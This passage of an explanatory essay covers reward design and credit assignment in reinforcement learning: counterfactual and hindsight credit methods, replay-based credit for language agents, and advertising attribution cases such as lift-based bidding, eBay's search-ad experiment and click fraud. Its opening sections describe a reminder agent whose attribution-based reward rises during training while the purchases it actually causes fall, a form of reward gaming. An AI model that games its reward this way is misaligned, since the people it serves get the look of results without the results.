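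As with trading, choosing when to stop is often a legitimate task. In *optimal stopping* problems, the agent decides only when to end a random process. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (2017) simulates cases that include buying a ticket while prices vary and replacing an ageing machine. An algorithm can learn when to stop without being told how the process works. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Time Optimal Stopping* (2026) sets out the problem for an agent that has only past runs of the process and the rewards along the way. Such an agent could also learn when to close a shop's campaign.

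### A better learner does more of it

Sending reminders on busy days is the optimal policy for the reward the shop chose, and training brings the agent closer to it. With a limit of ten reminders at 0.05 each, an untrained agent that sends them at random earns 1.47 credits under attribution and adds 0.92 purchases, while a fully trained one earns 5.70 and adds 0.20. Anyone watching the reward almost quadruple during training could reasonably mistake that for progress. More data or a better algorithm would only make the number of added purchases fall faster.

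The policy that takes credit for predicted outcomes may also be the easier one to learn. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn about an exogenous process without experimenting, because it sees the process unfold whatever it does. If the agent already knows the reward rule and the effects of its actions, it can always take the action that currently looks best, and its average loss per episode will shrink towards zero. If it doesn't know either of these, the guarantee no longer holds, and the paper proves that every algorithm that never experiments will keep losing reward at a steady rate on some problem.

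The reminder agent can therefore learn which days are busy just by watching, but it has to send reminders to learn what they contribute. Under attribution, knowing which days are busy is nearly enough. Maggiar describes training stock-control policies by replaying historical records, which works because the retailer's orders do not affect demand. If the shop trained its agent this way on a record of purchases made without reminders, the simulated reminders would have no effect. Under attribution, the agent would still earn 0.55 for a reminder on a busy day, after costs, and nothing for one on a quiet day, so it would learn to send all ten on busy days. Under payment for all purchases, the same training would teach it to send none, and it would have to try reminders on real customers to discover that they work on quiet days.

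## Can a learning algorithm tell skill from luck?

Suppose the shop rewards the reminder agent for every purchase, so that the agent has no reason to seek out busy days. The agent still has to work out which of its reminders caused purchases, using sales records in which most purchases had nothing to do with them. It may credit a reminder with a run of purchases that just happened to follow it. Some learning algorithms correct this mistake with more data, but others keep making it however much data they have.

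### Crediting everything that came before

Researchers call this problem *temporal credit assignment*. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, credits each action with its *return*, the sum of the rewards that come after it, and makes actions with high returns more likely. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) likens this approach to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

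REINFORCE is nevertheless right on average. If the agent sometimes sends a reminder and sometimes waits in the same situation, purchases that would have happened anyway follow both choices equally often, so they cancel out in the long run, though this can take a lot of data. The shop's 100-day sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.6 purchases, and one reminder on a quiet day adds 0.10. The agent would need about 5,400 records of 100 days with the reminder, and as many without it, for that difference to reach two standard errors. If it credited each reminder only with purchases on the same day, about 70 days of each kind would be enough.

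That shortcut works because each reminder in this example affects only the day it goes out. Algorithms usually don't know how long an effect takes, and many give more credit to recent actions. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, call this using time as a proxy for cause and effect. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, illustrate the flaw with a student who turns over a marked exam paper and sees a good grade. Studying earned the grade, but an algorithm that favors recent actions would give more credit to turning the paper over, as would last-touch attribution.

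### Subtracting what the agent expected

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline. The algorithm credits an action with the return minus V(s), the return it expected from that state before acting. This difference is an estimate of the advantage. If the agent expected 11 purchases and saw 12, the action gets a credit of 1 instead of 12.

Subtracting V(s) does not distort what the agent learns. REINFORCE multiplies each credit by the direction that would make the chosen action more likely, and these directions cancel when weighted by the policy's own probabilities π(a | s), because the probabilities always sum to 1:

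Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

Any amount that is the same for every action in a state therefore has no effect on average.

This baseline removes only the luck that the agent could predict. If the agent knows that today is busy, V(s) already includes the extra purchases. Luck revealed later still affects what the agent learns. In an example from Mesnard and colleagues, Alice joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her partner Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. Alice had expected an even chance of winning, so the algorithm treats the victory as better than expected and reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes.

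### Using what happened later

Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the usual question around. Instead of asking what an action will lead to, their method asks how likely the agent was to have taken that action, given what happened later. It compares this *hindsight* probability h with the policy's original probability π. By Bayes' rule, for an action a in state x and a later event y,

h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(y | x, a) / P(y | x)

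If the action did not influence the event, the ratio is 1. The method multiplies each later reward by the ratio minus 1, so rewards that the action did not influence are multiplied by zero.

Suppose the reminder agent sends reminders on a random half of days. On a quiet day, the chance of a purchase is 0.15 with a reminder and 0.05 without, or 0.10 overall. Learning that the customer bought something raises the probability that the agent sent a reminder from 0.50 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. On a busy day, it raises the probability only to 0.508, a ratio of 1.016. Multiplying the ratio minus 1 by the overall chance of a purchase gives an average credit of 0.05 for a quiet-day reminder and 0.01 for a busy-day one. Purchases are six times as common on busy days, but reminders sent then get a fifth as much credit, in line with their smaller effect on purchases.

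The agent has to learn the hindsight probabilities from data, and they help only if the later event contains the right information. Mesnard and colleagues instead use later events to improve the baseline. By the end of the soccer game, Alice knows how good Megan is, and Alice had no effect on Megan's skill. A baseline that includes that skill would have predicted the win, so Alice would get almost no credit for it.

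The method restricts which later information the baseline can use. Suppose the shop's baseline included whether the customer clicked on the reminder. Many customers who click go on to buy, so a click would raise the baseline, and the reminder would lose credit for a sale it had caused. In the extreme case, a baseline that included the return itself would always equal the return, so every action would get zero credit and the agent would learn nothing.

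Mesnard and colleagues therefore require the later information to be statistically independent of the agent's action, given the state. They prove that, under this condition, the method gives the correct average update and its advantage estimates vary no more than those made with the ordinary baseline. The customer's payday would qualify, even if the agent learned of it a week later. Without independence, the algorithm can correct the baseline by multiplying it by the inverse of the hindsight ratio, but this adds noise, and it fails if the later information rules out some actions the agent might have taken.

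Sometimes the designers know which information is safe to give the baseline. When training a program to play the video game StarCraft II, for example, they can include the opponent's private view of the game. When they don't know, a neural network has to learn a summary of the rest of the episode that predicts the return but contains no information about the action.

### Replaying the episode with other actions

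Li and colleagues argue that none of these methods fully separates skill from luck, and that doing so requires a *structural causal model*. Such a model has variables inside it (here the states, actions and rewards), random influences from outside it, a probability distribution for those influences, and a function that determines each inside variable from the others and the outside influences. For a Markov decision process, one of these functions is

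next state = f(state, action, luck)

Fixing the luck at every step fixes the whole episode, so one can ask what would have happened in that episode, with the same luck, if the agent had acted differently.

The *natural total effect* measures this for any set of actions Z in an episode:

NTE(Z) = E[Y − Y_Z]

Y is the return the agent actually got. Y_Z is the return it would have got if a baseline policy had chosen the actions in Z instead. The average covers only luck consistent with what happened in the episode. During training, the baseline policy is the agent's current policy, so the comparison is with what the agent usually does, whereas the definition of contribution uses doing nothing as the baseline.

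Actions often matter only in combination, so the method divides the total among them using *Shapley values* from game theory. It credits each action with the average loss caused by replacing it, taken over every possible order of replacing the actions one at a time.

In a shortened version of the paper's main test, the agent takes two actions. The first chooses between a "skill" branch and a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the right second action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip immediately sets the reward to 1 or 0, and the second action has no effect. The baseline policy chooses at random. Suppose the agent chose the skill branch and then the right second action, for a return of 1.

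| Actions replaced | Expected return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| First only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Replacing the first action lowers the result by 0.25 if the last action is still in place and by nothing if the last action has already been replaced, so its credit is the average, 0.125. Replacing the last action lowers the result by 0.50 if it is replaced first and by 0.25 if it is replaced second, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.50, the amount by which the agent beat random play.

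On the luck branch, replacing the last action never changes anything, so that action gets zero credit. The first action gets +0.25 when the coin lands well and −0.25 when it lands badly. A single lucky gamble therefore still gets credit, though the credit averages to zero over many episodes.

Li and colleagues set out four criteria for causal credit, and prove that their values meet them:

- *Causal admissibility*: an action that did not affect the outcome gets zero credit.
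- *Causal power*: an action that did affect it gets some credit, positive or negative.
- *Causal normality*: when effects are equal, an action gets more credit if the alternatives it is compared with are more probable under the baseline policy.
- *Causal effect scaling*: with the same baseline policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They also prove that replacing the original rewards with these credits leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is desirable if the reward is sound, but if the shop bases the reward on attribution, the optimal policy is still to send reminders on busy days.

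### The SkillLuck test

The full test, called SkillLuck, has 100 steps, and only the first and last actions can matter. Li and colleagues first compared how different methods assign credit under a random policy. Only the advantage and the new method gave zero credit to the last action on the luck branch. But the advantage also gave zero credit to the first action, because a random policy earns 0.5 on average on either branch. Only the new method gave the first action more credit on the successful skill trajectory than on the luck trajectory.

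The researchers then trained agents with the new method and ten others, including REINFORCE, hindsight credit assignment, the method of Mesnard and colleagues, and PPO, a standard algorithm on which the new method builds. They ran each method 50 times at each noise level, and each agent had 3,000 episodes to learn to choose the skill branch and the right last action. With no noise in the rewards, several older methods matched or beat the new one. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end in the same final observation, which does not reveal which branch the agent took.

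With random noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method did better than all the others, and REINFORCE and PPO failed. Over 100 steps, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the best policy on the skill branch earns only about half a point more than the luck branch. The new method can detect this small difference because the recorded episode and its replay share much of their noise, which cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Each episode takes twice as much simulation, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

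The new method used computation less efficiently in a second test, Combinatorial Lock, where the agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row and can give up at any point for a smaller reward. Every run began with one successful trajectory in memory. Combined with a technique for revisiting important past episodes, the new method was the only one that worked on chains longer than ten steps. But it ran 16 simulated replays for every real episode, so its advantage was in the number of real episodes, not in total simulation. It also got worse on the longest chains, where replacing actions at random almost always breaks the sequence.

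The credit each action gets also depends on the baseline policy. In a small maze where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, comparing its actions with random movement spreads the credit almost evenly over the 13 steps. Comparing them with a policy that can already walk to the goal gives the steps after the door almost no credit.

All of these environments are small, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The shop can't go back to this morning and try again without sending its customer the reminder. In simulation, an algorithm can approximate both potential outcomes, so the method suits software tasks better than sales records.

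### Copying the winners

The *Decision Transformer* and similar methods learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They train a model to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. To use the model, one specifies a high return and takes the action it predicts. The model in effect copies whatever agents did in the episodes that turned out well.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when outcomes depend on chance. In their simplest example, one action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third action is also a gamble, but it never pays exactly 1. If the recorded agents chose among the three equally often, then among the episodes with a return of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A model asked for a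 return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time:

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. The episodes the model copies never include the losing gambles. Hindsight credit assignment also estimates which action probably preceded a given outcome, but it averages over all outcomes, including the losses, so it correctly gives the gamble a low score.

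Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if the fact that an episode reached the goal gives no information about how the environment's chance events turned out. A return of 1 fails this condition, because any gamble in an episode with that return must have succeeded. Their alternative, ESPER, groups the recorded episodes so that an episode's group reflects what the agent tended to do but not how lucky it was. It then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example, each of the three actions could have its own group, and the label for the gamble that sometimes returns 1 would be −2.5.

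The best possible average score on each task was 1.0. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. The ordinary return-conditioned model scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. Paster and colleagues think researchers had missed the problem because most of the standard tests involved little or no chance. In 2026, Li and colleagues still list the Decision Transformer among the methods that confuse an agent's influence with randomness in the environment.

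### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A model can also go wrong by copying an expert who had information the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the items before it, learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

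In those records, a prize follows every choice, so it is correct to predict that the expert will find one. But when the model chooses, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

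The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose a sequence model learns from the records of an agent that had access to the customer's paydays and sent all its reminders on busy days. A purchase follows 62 per cent of the reminders in those records. If the model cannot identify busy days and sends reminders at random, it will still predict a 62 per cent success rate, but the true rate is just under 20 per cent. Purchases followed the old agent's reminders mainly because it sent them on busy days.

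The solution is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*. In the notation of causal inference, the model should use P(prize | do(open box 1)), which is one half, instead of P(prize | open box 1), which is 1. The first expression doesn't count the choice of box as evidence about the prize, as it would be if the expert had chosen. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. This requires knowing what caused what in the original records, which the records alone may not show. The problem shrinks when the model has nearly all the information the expert had.

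Ortega and colleagues point out that asking a model for a high return creates the same delusion. The user chooses the target, but the model treats it as evidence that circumstances are favourable.

### Credit in language agents

Language agents are language models that work through a task in steps, for example by searching for documents before answering a question. Many learn from a single reward at the end of each episode, or attempt at a task. GRPO, a common training method, compares that reward with those of other attempts at the same task and applies the resulting score to every word the agent wrote in the episode. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) notes that this punishes a good search in a failed episode and rewards a useless one in a lucky episode.

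These agents often work in software that can return to an earlier state, so researchers can test a decision by replaying it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, save the state before a decision, run both the agent's action and an alternative, let the same model finish both versions, and compare the final scores. Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a second model predicts the credit d for each one, and the method checks a random selection. If it checks a decision with probability q and observes a difference D, the credit becomes

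d + (D − d) / q

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true difference is 1, and each decision has a one in four chance of being checked. A checked decision then gets a credit of 3.4 and an unchecked one gets 0.2, so the average credit is exactly 1, but individual corrections can be very large.

The method must pick the alternative without using information about the action it will be compared with. If a bad search were always compared with an even worse alternative, it would appear to be a good decision. Mesnard and colleagues keep information about the action out of their baseline for the same reason.

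On two sets of questions that require linking several facts, the method got both the answer and all the supporting evidence right 56.7 and 36.8 per cent of the time, about 4 points more than a method with the same access to replays. The gain built up over many updates, and a single update on identical data showed no clear difference. A rival method did slightly better on a third set of questions and, with the largest computing budget, also did better on one of the first two. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the labels used for checking claims, most of the advantage disappeared, because replay compares scores accurately even when the scores are wrong.

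Surio and colleagues make replays less noisy by reusing the original episode's random numbers after the changed decision. A language model picks each word partly at random, so two replays can otherwise end differently for reasons unrelated to the decision. With reused numbers, if the decision made no difference, the replay usually ends the same way and the credit is zero. The credit had the wrong sign 21.7 per cent of the time with fresh random numbers and 6.9 per cent with reused ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 37.4 per cent under GRPO to 42.7 per cent with their method, which used 1.7 times as much generated text. Giving GRPO twice the text raised its accuracy only to 38.1 per cent.

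Other methods estimate credit without replaying each decision. *TreeHCA* (2026) adapts hindsight credit assignment to language agents, whose histories rarely repeat, and warns that the most important decisions may have few comparable alternatives.

Better results after training do not prove that a credit signal credited the right steps. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested two common signals in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One uses a large language model to rate each step as harmful, neutral or helpful. The other, a form of hindsight credit, measures the probability the agent's model assigns to an action when given the episode's outcome. Zhang compared both signals with the results of replaying each step with other actions. The language model's ratings agreed weakly with the replays, with a typical rank correlation of 0.11 within an episode. The hindsight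 signal's correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from chance.

The replays are themselves an imperfect benchmark. Zhang replayed 172 steps in two rounds, running each of five actions 16 times per step in each round, for a total of 27,520 runs. The sizes of the effects correlated fairly well between rounds (0.74), but the ranking of steps by effect was much less consistent (rank correlation 0.33). Only three of the 172 steps had an effect clearly different from zero. The two signals could therefore still contain information about cause despite their weak scores.

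Zhang also tried to rescue 30 failed episodes using the signals. The hindsight signal chose the step to return to, and earlier replays chose which new action to try there. Some of the episodes would have succeeded on a second attempt with no change, so Zhang also reran the original action from the same step. The new action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over that baseline. The advantage over a rescue that started from a randomly chosen step was 3.3 points, with a margin of error from −2.1 to 13.3. That range includes zero, so the hindsight signal may have been no better than chance at choosing the step.

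## What happened when advertising algorithms were paid by attribution?

In online advertising, software does much the same job as the shop's reminder agent. It decides who sees an ad and when, and the advertiser often pays only if a purchase follows.

### Bidding for people who were going to buy

When someone opens a web page with ad space, the site can auction that space while the page loads. Advertisers usually hire a *demand-side platform*, a company whose software bids for them based on data about the person and the page. Under *cost-per-action* pricing, the platform buys the ad space with its own money. The advertiser then pays the platform a fixed amount for each purchase, or other desired action, that the advertiser credits to it.

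*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) describes last-touch attribution, which credits a purchase to the last relevant ad the buyer was shown, as the industry's standard credit rule. If the advertiser pays $100 per attributed purchase and a person who sees the ad will buy with probability p, showing it earns the platform p × $100 on average, so the platform bids that amount. Xu and colleagues call this *value-based bidding*. It ignores how likely the person was to buy without the ad, so the platform will bid a lot to show a Pampers ad to a loyal Pampers buyer.

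In an example with two people, rival platforms bid $3.50 for each. *Lift-based bidding* makes the bid proportional to the ad's contribution, here at $200 per additional purchase.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of purchase with the ad | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Chance of purchase without it | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Contribution of the ad | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Value-based bid | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Lift-based bid | $2.00 | $3.80 |

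The value-based bidder wins user A. The advertiser can then expect 0.04 purchases from A and 0.001 from B, or 0.041 in total. If the lift-based bidder wins user B instead, the advertiser can expect 0.03 purchases from A and 0.02 from B, or 0.05 in total. But the platform pays $3.50 for the ad space either way. It earns $4.00 for showing the ad to A, a profit of 50 cents, and only $2.00 for showing it to B, a loss of $1.50, even though the ad to B is more useful to the advertiser.

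### More purchases, less profit

Xu and colleagues prove that this conflict is general, at least in a simplified market. Two platforms bid for the same advertiser in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid. Write p for a person's chance of buying with the ad and Δp for the ad's contribution. The value-based platform bids αp and the lift-based platform bids βΔp, where α and β are fixed prices. The value-based platform therefore wins the people for whom

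Δp / p < α / β

and the lift-based platform wins the rest. The ratio Δp / p is the share of the credit that the ad has earned, which is 25 per cent for user A and 95 per cent for user B.

When the prices are set so that both platforms get the same total credit, less than α/β of the value-based platform's credit is contribution, compared with more than α/β of the lift-based platform's. The lift-based platform therefore brings the advertiser more purchases, which is the first theorem.

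The second theorem concerns cost. The lift-based platform pays its rival's bid, αp, for each person it wins and receives p in credit, so it pays α per credited purchase. The value-based platform pays βΔp, which is less than αp for the people it wins, so it pays less than α per credited purchase. A platform that switches to lift-based bidding therefore does more for its client and makes less money. Per purchase *caused*, the lift-based platform pays less than β and the value-based platform pays β, but nobody bills the advertiser on that basis.

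Xu and colleagues propose changing how the advertiser credits purchases. If the advertiser credits the platform with a purchase only with probability a, a platform seeking profit bids p × a × the price per credited purchase. If a is proportional to the relative lift, Δp / p, the p cancels and the bid is proportional to Δp. In the example, the advertiser could credit 25 per cent of A's purchases and 95 per cent of B's, and pay $200 for each credited one. Acting only for its own profit, the platform would then bid $2.00 for A and $3.80 for B. It would win B and make 30 cents. The advertiser would pay $200 per additional purchase, compared with $400 when the platform won A under the old rule.

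This requires an estimate of Δp that both sides accept, and neither side can observe it.

### The test at Yahoo

Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of bidding on Yahoo's demand-side platform. To estimate lift, they trained a model to predict a person's chance of acting from their recent searches, page views, ads seen and other history. They ran it twice for each opportunity, once as if the person had just seen the ad and once as if they had not, and took the difference. More than 90 per cent of actions usually came from people who had seen none of that advertiser's ads on the platform, so they trained the model on these people's histories too.

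The researchers split users at random into three equal groups. One group saw no ads from the test campaigns, a value-based bidder handled the second and a lift-based bidder handled the third. Five advertisers each ran a campaign for a week and divided their budgets equally between the two bidders. Both bidders spent their full budgets. Because the advertiser paid a fixed price per credited action, both bidders received the same credit. The researchers counted all actions in each group for three weeks from the start.

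| Advertiser | Actions with no ads | Actions with value-based bidding | Actions with lift-based bidding | Actions credited to each bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 714 | 826 | 50 |
| 2 | 823 | 896 | 980 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 1,477 | 1,509 | 240 |
| 4 | 1,892 | 2,016 | 2,471 | 200 |
| 5 | 5,610 | 6,708 | 8,291 | 500 |

Advertiser 4 paid each bidder for 200 actions. Compared with the group that saw no ads, the value-based group had 124 more actions and the lift-based group had 579 more. The lift-based bidder spent only 3 per cent more on ad space than the value-based bidder, but it received no extra payment to cover this. Across the five advertisers, it spent between 1 and 38 per cent more. It bought more ads but paid less for each, because it avoided competing for people whom every other platform also expected to make a purchase.

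For advertiser 3, the value-based bidder got credit for 240 actions, although its group had only 39 more than the group without ads. Chance could explain those 39, since the difference between two groups of this size would have a standard deviation of about 54 if actions were independent. Even a true contribution of 150, about two standard deviations above 39, would be well below 240, so most likely a large part of the credit was unearned.

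Last-touch attribution sometimes gave bidders less credit than they contributed. This happened to the value-based bidder for advertiser 1 (credit of 50 against a contribution of 72) and advertiser 5 (500 against 1,098), and to the lift-based bidder for every advertiser except the third. Xu and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. Other platforms may have shown the last ad in some cases, and actions were still counted after the bidders' budgets for credited actions ran out.

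The lift-based group had the most actions for all five advertisers. Its lead over the value-based group is far too large to be chance for advertisers 4 and 5, and fairly clear for advertiser 1. The lead is borderline for advertiser 2 and could easily be chance for advertiser 3. If some users acted several times, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than calculated here. Many people in the two advertised groups never saw an ad, which adds noise. Later designs such as *ghost ads* reduce this noise by recording which people in the control group would have seen an ad.

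### Bidding again after a click

A platform can also waste money by bidding for credit it already has. Criteo, a French advertising company, worked mostly for advertisers who credited the last click in the 30 days before a purchase. *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (2017), by Diemert, Meynet and colleagues, describes how the standard bidder learned from data labelled under this rule. If a person clicked on three ads and then bought something, the data marked the third click as a success and the first two as failures. Credited purchases therefore seemed especially likely just after a click, so the bidder raised its bids sharply then.

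But a person who has just clicked on the platform's ad will already bring it the credit if they buy soon. Another click would add little to its chance of payment, and the researchers doubted that more ads would make the person more likely to buy. They estimated how quickly a platform's chance of receiving credit fades after a click, using the formula e^(−λδ), where δ is the time since the click and λ is the rate of decay. Their new bidder multiplies each bid by

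1 − e^(−λδ)

The multiplier is zero immediately after a click and rises towards one as the platform's chance of still getting credit falls. It is one half when that chance has fallen to one half.

The researchers replayed old auctions to compare this bidder with the standard one. It scored 14 per cent worse when they valued ads by last click and 12 per cent better when they used their own attribution model. So the replay mainly confirmed that each bidder did well under the rule it had learned from. In live tests with a milder version of the multiplier, a long-term measure of the value Criteo generated for advertisers, minus cost, rose by 5.5 per cent. People saw fewer ads and Criteo's short-term revenue fell, as expected from the second theorem.

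This bidder estimates how much an ad adds to the platform's chance of getting credit for a purchase, but it still doesn't estimate whether the ad causes the purchase. In the hours after a click, this approach happens to bring it closer to lift-based bidding.

### Lift-based bidding under existing contracts

The Yahoo model learned from past campaigns, in which the platform had chosen who saw the ads. The platform showed the most ads to the people it bid most for, and many of them were likely to buy anyway. A model trained on these records can therefore wrongly attribute their purchases to the ads. Researchers at CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, corrected for this by giving more weight to people who had seen a number of ads that was unlikely for someone like them. If a person had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing that many, their record counts ten times. The correction works only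 if the data include everything that influenced both the bidding and the person's behaviour.

*Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the method in a campaign for an electronics retailer. The test counted store visits from phone location data. About 467,000 people were in the lift-based group and 3.3 million in the conventional one. The lift-based group saw 28 per cent more ads per person and clicked 46 per cent less. It made 0.9 per cent more visits, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each ad shown to the lift-based group cost about a quarter as much, because rival platforms were not competing as hard for the same people. The test had no group without ads, so it could not measure how many visits either system caused.

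A platform that charges by the click cannot easily accept 46 per cent fewer clicks, so *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (Moriwaki et al., 2022) multiplies the predicted lift by the predicted chance of a click. The resulting bids favour people whom the ad may influence, in places where people tend to click. The paper adapts to the existing contracts instead of asking advertisers to pay for lift because nobody can observe lift and the parties might not agree on an estimate of it, while everyone understands a bill for clicks.

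The new system ran for a week in a department store's campaign, alongside a conventional bidder, two other lift-based bidders and a group that saw no ads, with about 267,000 people in each. Click rates held up, and the platform spent a 45 per cent smaller share of its click income on ad space than under conventional bidding. In this campaign, at least, the platform could use predicted lift without giving up its profit.

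The benefit to the advertiser is much less certain. The paper reports that each additional store visit cost about a fortieth as much under lift-based bidding as under conventional bidding. Visits exceeded those of the group without ads by 0.4 per cent under the conventional bidder and by 1.5 to 1.8 per cent under the lift-based ones. Each average had a standard error of about 1.6 per cent, so none of these gains is clearly different from zero, and the ratio between them could have almost any value. The lift-based bidders also had a tenth of the conventional bidder's budget, which accounts for most of the fortyfold difference. A small budget can go to the best opportunities first, so the cost per additional visit may rise with a larger budget.

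### eBay turns off its search ads

Search engines sell ads next to their results and charge the advertiser for each click. An advertiser therefore spends more when more people search for it, even if the ads change nobody's behaviour. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014) measured the effect of such ads at eBay, where they worked at the time.

The first test covered ads shown to people who searched for "eBay", who were presumably on their way to the site already. In March 2012, eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft but continued on Google for comparison. It kept 99.5 per cent of the clicks, because people used the free link in the ordinary results instead.

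The main experiment covered other searches, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul". eBay was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations. It stopped these ads for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US media market regions, covering about 30 per cent of the country. It chose the regions by a partly random procedure that matched them with others with similar past sales trends.

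eBay's tracking credited an ad with anything a user bought within 24 hours of clicking on it. Credited sales fell by more than 72 per cent in the regions without ads, and the rest was mostly error in locating users. Total sales hardly changed. The estimated effect of having the ads was 0.66 per cent, with a standard error of 0.55, so it could have been zero.

Blake and colleagues also calculated the return on advertising that eBay would have estimated without an experiment. A simple regression of sales on advertising spending gave a return of over 4,100 per cent. Allowing for differences between regions and dates reduced the estimate to over 1,400 per cent. The experiment gave an estimate of −63 per cent, a loss of 63 cents on each dollar spent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −124 to −3 per cent.

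The ads brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. They had no detectable effect on people who bought more often, who accounted for most of the spending on ads. Even users who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4 per cent of those purchases through a paid search link. An agent rewarded for purchases that eBay's tracking credited to ads would have valued these customers highly, because they clicked and then bought.

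These results cover short-term sales at eBay, a very well-known company. Blake and colleagues expect them to apply to other famous brands. A little-known shop might gain much more from the same ads, since most of its potential customers resemble eBay's new users.

### Faking the last touch

A value-based bidder shows real ads and follows its contract, but some companies have faked the clicks that earn credit. In *click flooding*, a company reports clicks from so many phones that it doesn't need to predict who will install the advertised app. The owners never clicked, but some later install the app for their own reasons, and the attribution system credits the false click. In *click injection*, the company can predict the install almost perfectly because software already on the phone detects that the owner is installing an app. The software reports a click just before the app first opens, so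 that the false click comes after any real one.

Both methods rely on false reports, unlike a real ad shown to someone who was about to buy.

Uber sued the mobile advertising agency Fetch in September 2017 for at least $40 million, accusing it of falsely taking credit for app downloads, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Sues Fetch Media For Fraudulent Ads*. Uber dropped the federal case that December to pursue related claims in a California state court, and Fetch sued Uber over unpaid bills, The Independent reported. A federal judge then paused Fetch's claims because they duplicated the state case, according to Courthouse News' *More Uber Disputes*.

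Uber also brought a case against Phunware, an advertising network it had hired indirectly. Uber's law firm, Reed Smith (2021), announced a multimillion-dollar win. According to the firm, documents and testimony confirmed that most of the installations Phunware claimed to have delivered came from click flooding.

Uber found the problem partly by turning ads off. *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem* (Rowe, 2021) recounts that Uber had blocked its ads from the news site Breitbart, but they kept appearing there. Uber paused a tenth of its advertising, expecting to gain far fewer new users, and discovered that the ads were not bringing them in. After more tests, it concluded that about $100 million of its $150 million budget had been unnecessary. Rowe does not describe the tests as randomised, and the $100 million may include both fraud and genuine ads that had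 no effect.

### The dispute over Honey

Honey is a free browser extension that looks for discount codes when a shopper reaches the checkout. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion. Online creators who recommend products have sued PayPal, alleging that Honey takes commissions they had earned.

These creators work in *affiliate marketing*. A creator posts a link to a shop, and clicking it stores the creator's identifier in the shopper's browser. If the shopper buys something, the shop reads the identifier and pays the creator a commission of up to 40 per cent of the price. If the shopper has followed several such links, the creator of the last one normally gets the whole commission.

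The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the creators' allegation that when a shopper interacts with Honey's pop-up at checkout, Honey briefly opens a hidden tab that replaces the creator's identifier with its own. They say that until at least December 2024 this happened even when Honey had found no discount and the shopper had only dismissed the pop-up. Many affiliate contracts require browser extensions to stand down when another affiliate's identifier is present. The creators allege that Honey did so only when it detected someone testing for compliance.

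No court has decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, Honey was in an ideal position to collect unearned credit, because a person at the checkout with a full basket is very likely to buy. Discounts may persuade some hesitant shoppers to finish, so Honey may have caused some sales, but presumably not by showing a pop-up that the shopper simply dismissed.

Whether the creators were legally entitled to the money is a separate question from who caused the sales. In November 2025, the judge dismissed an earlier version of the complaint, agreeing with PayPal that the creators' losses came from the last-click system, which PayPal does not control. The creators had also not shown that their contracts entitled them to the money. In January 2026, they filed a new version that quoted contracts with shops including Amazon and Dell. PayPal replied that some of those contracts allow extensions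 like Honey to earn the last click. On 22 June 2026, the judge found the creators' reading of the contracts plausible enough for the case to continue. *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), updated on 29 July 2026, lists the case as pending, with no settlement.

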